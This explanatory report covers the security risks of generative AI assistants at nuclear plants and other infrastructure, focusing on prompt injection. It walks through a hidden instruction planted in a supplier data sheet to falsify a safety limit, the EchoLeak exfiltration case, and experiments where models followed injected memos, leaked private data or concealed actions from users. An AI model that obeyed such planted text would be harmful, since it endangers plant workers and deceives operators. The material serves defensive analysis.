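# Cybersecurity risks of embedding generative AI in critical infrastructure

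## Industrial control systems, generative models and where they now meet

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems, such as energy, water, transport and health care, whose failure would seriously harm the public. Some operators of these systems have begun to use generative AI models, which produce text, code or other content on request. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which work with text. Staff at nuclear power plants use them to search decades of records and to prepare paperwork. Vendors are building versions that help diagnose equipment faults, and some researchers want AI to help run the equipment itself.

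An attacker can try to mislead an LLM through the text it receives or through its training data. Security engineers did not have either route in mind when they developed methods for assessing conventional control equipment. The harm depends on what the model connects to and how much people rely on its output.

### One pump, from sensor to control room

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. In a waterworks, for example, a pump fills a storage tank. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer near the pump. Many times a second, the PLC runs a short program that reads the inputs, applies the logic and sets the outputs. The program starts the pump's motor if the level is below 3 metres and stops it if the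 level is above 4 metres. Given the same readings and the same stored state, the PLC does the same thing every time, and an engineer can read the program and check each branch.

The PLC passes its readings up to a supervisory system, often a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which displays them to people in the control room. An operator there can see that the tank stands at 3.4 metres, acknowledge an alarm, or lower the stopping point from 4 metres to 3.8. Further up, a database called a historian keeps the readings for years, so an engineer can notice that the motor draws more current than it did last spring and request a new bearing through the company's ordinary business software.

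Engineers map these layers with the Purdue Model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. The table applies these levels to the pump, from the bottom up. Its last column draws on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

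| Purdue level | In the pump example | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor, valve | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that starts and stops the motor | Small pre-trained predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and the operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
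| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, purchasing, email | LLMs and agents for business processes; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

The models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive. They take in sensor data and output a number or a category, such as the chance that a bearing will fail. According to CISA, LLMs typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. Firewalls usually separate the layers, and some sites add a device that lets data travel only upward. A false statement on the business network therefore cannot start the pump by itself. It needs a route to the lower levels, such as a network connection or a technician who reads the statement and acts on it at the pump.

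A waterworks puts functional safety first because its failures are physical, whereas an office that handles customer records worries first about confidentiality. Functional safety means protecting people and equipment from physical harm by a malfunctioning control system. If the PLC fails to stop the motor, the tank overflows, so engineers may add a separate float switch that cuts the motor's power whatever the PLC is doing. Availability matters nearly as much. The town needs water at every hour, so nobody can restart the controller for a security update as casually as an office worker restarts a laptop, and a lock that keeps an operator out at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. Confidentiality generally comes after these. A single reading of the tank's level is of little use to a thief, but CISA warns that attackers can use a large central store of operating data to plan a more targeted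 attack on the equipment.

### How an LLM turns text into output

An LLM works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A full answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

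The picking is where chance enters. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the usual rule gives it the probability

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The pump is", and the candidates "running", "stopped" and "leaking" score 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. A lower temperature makes the favourite more likely, but as long as the software draws at random, the same question can produce "running" on Monday and "stopped" on Tuesday. Developers usually build this randomness in on purpose. Even when they turn it off, small rounding differences in the hardware can tip a close contest between two tokens, and one changed token alters everything after it. The PLC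 has no counterpart to this.

A second difference from the PLC matters more for security. The PLC stores the water level and the command to start the motor in separate places in memory, each with a fixed meaning, whereas an LLM receives the developer's standing instructions, the worker's question and any document the software has attached as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark off the parts of this sequence and train the model to treat them differently, but the marks are also tokens, and the trained behaviour can fail.

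A model's training also stops at some date and normally leaves out a company's private records. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) makes up for this by fetching documents from a store and giving them to the model to use in its answer. In a common design, the software cuts the documents into passages, and a different kind of model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a worker asks about seal failures, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the LLM's input with the question. The LLM then writes an answer, often with citations. The answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong passage or because the LLM misstated the right one.

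So far the model only emits text. An agent is a generative model connected to tools, so that its output can trigger actions. The surrounding software watches for a request in an agreed format, for instance the name of a function that creates a work order together with the pump's number. It runs the function and feeds the result back into the model's input, and the model may then make another request. What an agent can do to the world depends on which functions the engineers have connected and what permissions those functions carry. (Software companies use the word more loosely, and some products on sale as "agents" mostly look things up.)

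Security engineers decide what to defend by building a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, from whom, and how an attack could reach it. For the waterworks, they would start from a drawing of the system and mark what they need to protect, in this case water at a safe pressure. They would list possible attackers, such as a criminal on the internet, a contractor with a laptop or a disgruntled employee, and the access each one has. Next they would find every point where data crosses from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one, such as the link between the business network and the historian, and ask what a false, altered or missing message would do. They would rank the resulting attack paths by consequence and difficulty, choose protections, and record the risk they accept. This process depends on knowing how each component responds to its inputs. Engineers can go through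 a PLC's short list of commands one by one, but an LLM accepts any text, so nobody can list in advance how it will respond to each input.

### Four degrees of authority

Two tools built on the same LLM can carry very different risks depending on what happens to their output, so it helps to sort uses by how much authority that output has.

| Step | What the model produces | What happens next | For the pump |
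|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Existing records, or a short answer that points to them | A worker reads the records | Past reports of seal failures |
| Drafting | New text for a document | A person checks and approves it | Instructions for replacing the seal |
| Advising | A diagnosis or recommendation | A person decides whether to follow it | "Probably a worn bearing; reduce the speed" |
| Acting | A command or a change | Software carries it out, and nobody approves that particular step | The speed drops |

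The boundaries between these types of tool are not sharp. A summary of search results is already new text, and if a worker stops opening the underlying documents, a search tool becomes close to an advising tool even though its software hasn't changed. A tool's authority is also separate from its position in the Purdue model. An agent that orders spare parts takes action, but on the business network. A diagnostic assistant may run on the same network, yet its advice can lead a technician to open a valve at level 0.

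### Finding: the Diablo Canyon assistant

Diablo Canyon is a two-reactor nuclear plant on the California coast with an output of 2,256 megawatts. ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* puts the plant's share of the state's electricity at about 8%. The plant has more than 40 years of records, totaling millions of pages, and many were originally on microfiche. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the plant, told Utility Dive that an operational problem could mean "hours or days of work" searching the records before anyone started on a solution.

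In November 2024 PG&E and a local startup, Atomic Canyon, announced that a tool named Neutron Enterprise would take over much of that searching. They described it as the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described the tool as already in use, while Utility Dive reported a planned start in early 2025. The fullest account, The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (spring 2025), reports that by then the plant had eight Nvidia H100 processors on site to run the software, and that the first users were searching only public regulatory documents.

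PG&E planned a second phase for the third quarter of 2025, in which more employees would get access and the tool would use RAG to search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports. Nuclear Engineering International has since described the Diablo Canyon project as managing and indexing the plant's legacy technical documents, which suggests this phase went ahead.

The search runs on embedding models that Atomic Canyon named FERMI. The company first tried to train general-purpose LLMs on the 53 million pages in the public database of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Utility Dive that those attempts failed because the models struggled with the industry's vocabulary. Atomic Canyon then trained FERMI with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. The company advertises results 40% more accurate than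 "existing solutions", but that number is hard to use without knowing which solutions it compared.

Neutron Enterprise produces search results and short summaries, and it does not alter the documents. Zawalick called it a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". PG&E and Atomic Canyon told The Markup that the software runs without cloud access, so sensitive files stay on site. This protects the documents' confidentiality but does not affect whether the documents or their summaries are accurate.

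Lauderdale calls the tool low-risk because a worker whose search fails can "just fall back to the previous way they would search". This seems correct when a search returns nothing, since the worker can see that it failed, but a wrong summary that reads well gives no sign of failure. The Markup raises the possibility of incorrect summaries and notes that the original documents would remain unchanged, which is a safeguard only if people open them. PG&E bought the tool to save time. Zawalick estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year on searches and expected that figure to shrink sharply. Some of the saving will come from better search, but some may come from staff reading less, which would weaken the safeguard.

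Outside reactions were mostly favourable, with reservations about later uses. The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee learned of the project from the press. After two fact-finding visits, it called the use "positive" and reported no safety concerns. Tamara Kneese of the nonprofit Data & Society accepted that a narrow document search could help, but doubted that the use would stay that limited. PG&E's executives had already described a wider range of later uses to Utility Dive, including maintenance, operations and engineering design.

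### NIVA and the spread through the US fleet

Neutron Enterprise serves a single plant, whereas the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) serves the whole industry from a shared body of documents. Three industry organisations chose Atomic Canyon to build NIVA after a competition that began in 2025. According to Austin's slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US plants share operating lessons, sponsored the work, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association, and Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator, contributed expertise.

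After a six-month pilot, the group opened NIVA to the fleet on 18 August 2026. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants in service:

- The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guides and technical reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports.
- The Operating Experience Assistant searches accounts of past events and problems at plants by meaning as well as by keyword, and lets the user put follow-up questions to the results.

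The material is partly public and partly proprietary. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) mentions operating records and corrective procedures for equipment among the proprietary sources. Commercial plants that belong to the industry groups have access, and the pilot version required an INPO login. For a plant's own procedures and maintenance history, Atomic Canyon offers a separate on-site installation of Neutron, the platform NIVA runs on.

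Both assistants belong at the finding step. NIVA's answers include citations so that workers can check them against the records. It is harder to say how often the answers are right. Nuclear Engineering International says the Diablo Canyon work proved that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without "dangerous errors", but gives no test results. Austin's March 2026 slides include a note that every screenshot shows "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". In the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*, Lauderdale himself spoke of a need to create the industry's first benchmark for LLMs. The company gave itself six months to assemble the data, define the tasks and write up the results.

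In October 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer of AI during the year and that "most have taken it". The long passages of the article reprinted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) give no figure for "most", and accepting the offer could mean anything from a few engineers having logins to whole departments depending on the tool. NIVA's launch probably accounts for many of the offers, since it opened to every plant at once. Nuclearn, the other large supplier in the article, claims more than 65 US partners, but this isn't a count of reactors either, because it includes NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors. Figures like these would also miss the chatbots that staff use without approval.

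Nuclear plants are adopting AI because they must document nearly everything, down to "a crack in the sidewalk", and their skilled workforce is shrinking. Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent adds that technology companies want nuclear electricity for their data centres and are keen to see the industry revive.

According to the IEEE Spectrum article, the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon announced that NIVA is moving AI into "everyday operational use", but this seems to mean only that staff now use the tool in their daily work. No public account connects NIVA to a reactor's controls.

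### Drafting: work packages and improvement plans

Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle and Farley plants among others, uses assistants that its own employees built on Microsoft Copilot. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes three of them. One finds operating experience and has been in service since June 2025, another supplies safety procedures and federal workplace-safety guidance, and the third helps managers write improvement plans. The company counts more than 850 active Copilot users. Burkett is a communications manager at Southern Nuclear and reports no error rates, so the article is good evidence of what the tools are for but weak evidence of how well they work.

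The company calls these tools agents, but Burkett describes them retrieving information and helping to prepare text, and never mentions them operating equipment. Planners use two of the three to prepare work packages, the bundles of instructions and reference material that technicians take to a job. The safety assistant helps a planner make sure that the package includes the relevant precautions. Although the software runs on a business network, only one human check separates the text it generates from a technician's physical work on a machine. If the assistant leaves out a precaution, the planner has to notice that it is missing.

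Nuclearn's products similarly combine search and drafting. Plants use them to look up how someone solved an earlier problem and to submit filings to the federal government faster.

### Advising: fault diagnosis

NIVA's third assistant, meant for troubleshooting, was still in development when the other two launched. Austin describes its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". According to Nuclear Engineering International, it will take plant staff step by step through mechanical and systems problems and suggest where equipment may have failed. Each suggestion is meant to include citations so that engineers can check it against the plant's records before they start work.

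The timetable has slipped. Austin's slides scheduled the troubleshooting module for the second quarter of 2026, but in August World Nuclear News reported a pilot "targeted for later this year". The slides also scheduled "security implementation" for the second quarter, after the first assistants had reached the pilot. They do not specify what the security work involved, so this order may mean little.

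Moving from finding documents to diagnosing machines is a bigger change than the shared brand name suggests. A user can check a search tool's result by opening the cited document and seeing whether it answers the question. A diagnosis combines several documents with the present condition of a particular machine, so it can be wrong even when every citation is accurate. Checking it takes an engineer who could have made the diagnosis unaided, and the industry is short of such engineers.

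AI is also entering operator training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are integrating it into nuclear simulators for training and analysis. Simulators affect how operators respond to a reactor, even though they don't control one.

Outside the nuclear industry, CISA already lists recommendations to operators as a use of AI at Purdue level 3, where models may feed suggestions into supervisory systems. But it attributes the work at that level mainly to predictive models.

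### Acting: plans for reactor control

Some AI already acts on physical equipment. According to CISA, modern PLCs contain small predictive models that can help balance a load or hold a process in a safe state. These narrow models take a fixed kind of input and produce a fixed kind of output, and an engineer can put limits around them. A generative model that issued commands to a reactor would be different, and the public evidence so far shows only plans for one.

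The most ambitious plan comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose researchers presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, describes a five-layer AI system meant to control reactors from design to decommissioning. She objects that today's LLMs are opaque, while nuclear safety requires transparency. This is a fair objection to any design that puts an LLM in the control loop, but the announcement does not establish that ADANES would. In the United States, Microsoft and Nvidia have a joint project to apply AI across a plant's whole life, including "continuous operations", which could refer to scheduling and paperwork as easily as control.

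People in the American nuclear industry mostly rule out AI control of reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) reports that one expert, Zhao, believes the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors. Lauderdale has grown firmer over time. In spring 2025 he told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". By October 2026, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, he expected regulation and risk to keep AI out of operating decisions in both the short and long term. These are statements of intent by people with good commercial reasons to be cautious. An attacker would be more interested in what the software connects to and what its permissions allow. In Austin's slides, the key to the diagram of NIVA's proposed architecture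 lists RAG and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data and tools. NIVA's public descriptions mention only document retrieval, but developers also use the protocol to give agents tools that take actions.

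## Instructions hidden in the documents a model reads

The assistants now used at nuclear plants answer from documents that their users did not write, and an attacker who can alter one of those documents may be able to steer the answer. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker can type the text in themselves (direct injection) or have it arrive in a document, an email or other data that the model handles for someone else (indirect injection). Indirect injection is the greater concern for infrastructure because the attacker needs no account on the operator's systems.

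The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C describes the underlying mistake in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers combined their own instructions with untrusted text in a single prompt, then relied on the response as if the two were firmly separated. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues worked out the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Fritz, who co-wrote that paper, recalls in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that the group predicted the weakness before companies built models into applications of this kind.

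The 2023 paper described four routes by which hidden instructions can reach a model. An attacker can plant them on a web page and wait for a model to retrieve it, send them to an automated reader such as an email summariser, trick a user into pasting them, or use a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) summarises these routes as needing little skill or knowledge.

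### From a supplier's data sheet to a work order

Suppose the waterworks buys a new pump, and the supplier sends a PDF data sheet with the instruction that staff should stop the motor if the bearing reaches 80 °C. The waterworks uses a maintenance assistant, an LLM with RAG, to draft work orders from such documents.

More people can edit the sheet than the waterworks probably realizes. The supplier's engineers can, and so can the distributor who reposts the file, the firm that translates it, and anyone who breaks into a server or mailbox along the way. The attacker adds a passage meant for software, claiming that the temperature limit is out of date and giving a higher one. The passage is in white text on a white background, so people reading the sheet still see only the 80 °C limit.

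A purchasing clerk files the sheet in the document store. Software extracts the text and usually discards the colour and size of the letters, so the hidden passage looks like any other. The passage does nothing until a search returns it. To make that likely, the attacker puts it next to the genuine paragraph about bearings, so the two will probably stay together when the software splits the document.

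Months later, a planner asks the assistant how to inspect the bearing. The search finds the doctored piece of the data sheet, and the software adds it to the developer's standing instructions and the planner's question. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, so text from the data sheet can affect the output in the same way as the developer's instructions. The sheet has to have some effect, since an assistant that couldn't use its documents would be useless.

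The result is an ordinary-looking work order with the wrong limit and a citation to the supplier's real data sheet. A planner who opens the sheet will see 80 °C and catch the error, but one who only notices the citation won't. If the assistant is an agent, the hidden passage can also contain instructions to take actions, such as closing a work order or emailing a file.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that allowed this kind of attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material and put confidential text into a web address. The employee's software would then contact that address without the employee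 clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers.

That repair closed one path, but *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026) still counted Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot among the mature products that carefully written injections can exploit. Southern Nuclear's staff built their assistants on Microsoft Copilot, though this alone doesn't make those assistants vulnerable. EchoLeak also required outside email and internal files to reach the same model.

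### An experiment with industrial paperwork

Most tests of prompt injection involve chatbots, web browsers or coding tools. Watson and colleagues tested it in the kind of paperwork that passes between suppliers, factories and regulators. They gave five models six tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the result the attacker wanted.

| Task | What the model had to produce | Attack success rate |
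|---|---|---|
| Product data | A standard machine-readable description, from a data sheet | 70.4% |
| Quality control | An inspection report, from an inspector's notes and a list of defect codes | 70.4% |
| Chemical hazards | A hazard summary, from a supplier's safety data sheet | 64.0% |
| Maintenance | A work order, from sensor logs and technicians' notes | 64.0% |
| Procurement | Compliance data, from a vendor's quote | 62.8% |
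| Customs | Tariff codes and restricted-substance flags, from a shipping manifest | 59.0% |

Overall, 1,953 of 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded. Attacks at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those at a random place in the source document. The lower figure applies to a dishonest supplier, who can write to the document but not to the prompt. Watson and colleagues suspect that text close to the point where the model starts writing has more influence, but they did not test this. The pattern may not hold for newer models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection and failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

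The success rate varied far more by model than by task. It was 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic and 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It was 83.8% for Mistral-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, three small models that anyone can download. These three averaged about 86% and the two commercial models about 33%, so the overall figure of 65.1% mostly reflects which models the researchers picked. The results for small models still matter to operators that want to keep their files on site, because these models run on modest hardware.

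Each attack had one of five aims. The table gives the results for the two commercial models. (The GPT-4o figure for suppression is inferred from that model's average.)

| Attacker's aim | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override: replace part of the task with another | 0% | 30% |
| Schema break: ruin the required format | 1% | 46% |
| Exfiltration: reveal text that should stay private | 2% | 40% |
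| Suppression: leave out required information | 5% | about 63% |
| Falsification: replace a true fact with a false one | 45% | 100% |

Falsification was the most successful aim on every task and accounts for roughly five in six of the successful attacks on the Claude model.

The paper has two discrepancies. It describes two delivery methods, five aims with three variants each, five models, six tasks and five documents per task, which would give 4,500 trials, not 3,000. The researchers probably ran only two variants of each aim, which would give exactly 3,000. The paper also lists its Anthropic model as "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" but reports results for "Claude Sonnet 5", so the 10.7% could belong to either model. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6 in Sonnet 5's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release.

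The experiment has other, more obvious limits. Language models wrote the documents from templates. The researchers reviewed and edited them, but real supplier files are longer and messier. Three of the five models are small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The researchers did not test the defences that a careful developer would add, or whether a human reviewer would have noticed the errors.

The scoring calls for caution because a program judged each attack by searching the output for recognisable text included in the attack. In one procurement trial, the Claude model warned that the document contained an instruction to change the price to $0.01 and correctly used the real total of $11,040. A program that searched the whole output for the false price would have counted this as a success for the attacker. In another trial, the model flagged a suspicious passage but repeated the confidential reference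 number in its warning, which was a real leak. The researchers also did not check whether the models' normal output was correct, so a weak model may have left out some of the "suppressed" facts even without an attack.

### Why false facts get through

An order to abandon the task stands out because no genuine data sheet contains one. Developers can train a model on many examples of such orders so that it ignores them. False corrections are harder to train against because genuine data sheets are full of revision notes and superseded values, and an assistant that ignored these would give dangerous advice. Watson and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker using a falsifying injection tells the model that one piece of information is wrong and needs changing, as an honest user often does.

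The maintenance results are worse than the Claude model's 45% average. Falsification succeeded in 97% of the work-order trials across all five models. If the researchers divided the trials evenly, there were 100 of these, 20 per model, and three failed. Even if all three failures were on the Claude model, the attack succeeded on it 17 times in 20. The scoring problem may have inflated this number, but it is still a poor result for the task most like the pump example.

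Another experiment found a similar weakness when the attacker wanted private data. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked models to prepare a product offer from a customer's profile and added a memo claiming that certain private details were required, for instance for an audit. An explicit policy restricted the use of those details in 90 of the 120 sessions, but the models still included them in 40 of those 90. The strictest policy reduced this to 8 sessions in 30. All eight involved Claude models, while the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing under that policy. With only 24 sessions per model, the exact rates mean little, but the models often followed a memo that looked like routine procedure over a written rule.

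An attacker can also leave out the instruction and change the visible 80 °C to 110 °C. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly would copy the false number, because this is no longer prompt injection, and a human planner might copy it too. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important values against a second source, which helps in both cases unless the attacker has also corrupted the document store that holds the second source.

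### Marking, training and separation

The easiest defence is to mark the untrusted text. The software can put tags around a retrieved document or insert an unusual character between its words, and the model's standing instructions are to treat anything marked this way as data. David C cites work at Microsoft which found that this marking makes injection harder. It can't make injection impossible, because the model processes the marks as tokens, like the rest of the text.

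Developers also train models to give some parts of the input more authority than others. In one approach, the model learns to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to ignore any instructions in a tool's output. In another, which Meta used for its SecAlign models, the model learns to prefer responses that ignore an injected instruction over responses that follow it.

Schmotz and colleagues point out that both defences rely on the assumption that genuine data contains no instructions. They studied "skills", which are files of instructions that users install to teach an agent a new task. One of their test files, for making presentations, includes an instruction to back up each document to an outside server. The same instruction could be a sensible backup or theft, depending on whether the company or an attacker owns the server. In the tests, some frontier models carried out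 up to 80% of the malicious instructions.

Injected instructions are hard to detect in maintenance documents. A procedure for replacing a seal consists almost entirely of instructions, some of which tell the reader to isolate a pump or bypass an interlock. Software, including filters that screen incoming text for injected instructions, can't flag the document just because it contains commands, and deciding which ones are wrong takes knowledge of the plant.

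A stronger defence separates reading documents from taking actions. When the planner requests a work order, one model receives only that request and draws up a plan, such as finding the bearing's temperature limit, inserting it in a template and saving a draft. A second model reads the data sheet but has no tools and can return only what the plan requires, in this case a number in degrees. Ordinary software checks the format and carries out the plan. An instruction to send an email, hidden in the data sheet, has no effect because the second model cannot send one and the first never receives the data sheet.

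This protects the sequence of actions even if the reading model does what the attacker wants, but it does not protect the number that model returns. If the model returns 110 instead of 80, the software puts 110 in the work order unless somebody has set a range that excludes it. Schmotz and colleagues note that the design also depends on making the plan before reading the documents. That suits a form with fixed fields but not troubleshooting, where the next step often depends on the manual's information about the last one.

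### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least some of the time, including Meta's SecAlign-70B.

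In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused the harm and stayed hidden from the user. In one scenario, an assistant checked a user's email. A successful injection made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary, so the user saw nothing wrong. A person who approves an agent's work from its final report would be in the same position. The agent's log records such actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. However, the competition gave attackers an unrealistic advantage, because they could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for.

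An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed if it is repeated many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts give about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because in some situations the attack fails however often it is repeated. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface, without added safeguards, had a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would make success almost certain by then. Instructions hidden in a supplier's data sheet can be tried repeatedly with no further work by the attacker, since many operators may file the sheet and each planner's question can retrieve it again. However, the attacker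 usually can't see which attempts worked, and so has trouble improving the text.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks from Dziemian and colleagues' series of competitions. The attacks' success rate was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Among other companies' models, the best reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls that model significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

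Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give false confidence, so it also used an automated attacker that learns from its failures. In coding tasks, a new, stronger version of this attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% when Anthropic added a check on incoming text. These rates are closer to a worst case than to everyday risk, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each.

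All of the successful attacks in that test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to that model when a classifier flags it as related to hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older model, because the classifier decided which requests it received. Still, an operator that buys a product for the strength of its main model should ask which other models may handle the same text.

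Independent studies report very different attack success rates, depending on the attacks and models they include. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested known, hand-written attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers a wider range of models, including some older ones, found an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when a fixed rule judged the same outcomes.

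Developers produce many of the most detailed figures themselves, and outsiders have questioned how developers present those figures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Anthropic disclosed the decline, but the reviewers thought it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

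### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. An LLM has no such separate channel. Developers use marking and training to try to add a distinction between commands and other text that the underlying technology doesn't make.

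He suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with an LLM they can only make the trick less likely and less damaging. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and says an LLM may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

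Fritz traces the problem to the same missing separation and says it is unclear how to impose one. He is a little more hopeful about research, and points to other areas of machine learning where mathematicians have proved that certain attacks cannot succeed. Nobody has such a proof for prompt injection in a general-purpose LLM. The measurements from 2026 fit David C's view fairly well, since the success rate of known attacks has fallen a long way, but that of attackers who adapt has fallen much less. They also show that some models are riskier than others, even though none has a complete fix. A failure rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable in a tool that finds old reports, but much less so in one that sets a temperature limit.

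A model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule David C passes on from an online discussion between two developers. Under this rule, an assistant at the waterworks that reads the supplier's data sheet could suggest a bearing limit, as the supplier does, but could not issue the work order.

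## Filters and how they fail

A filter, often called a guardrail by vendors, is a check inside or around a model that is meant to block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. At the waterworks, a filter could stop the attack when the software fetches the doctored data sheet, while the model writes the work order, or when the assistant tries to issue the order. Most filters are also models, and they make mistakes.

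### What each filter examines

| Filter | What it examines | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | The model's whole input and the answer so far | Whether the model answers or declines |
| Input classifier | A question or a retrieved document | Whether the text scores above a danger threshold |
| Output classifier | The answer as the model writes it | Whether to cut the answer off |
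| Action rule | A requested action and its values | Whether fixed logic allows it |
| Detection model | Alarms, sensor readings or network traffic | Which events look abnormal or urgent |

Developers build refusal into the model itself by training it on requests that it should decline, so the same process produces its answers and its refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that anyone who holds a model's files can cheaply remove this training. The developer also can't repair copies that run on other people's computers, so a plant that runs a downloadable model on site to keep its records private has to install any fixes itself.

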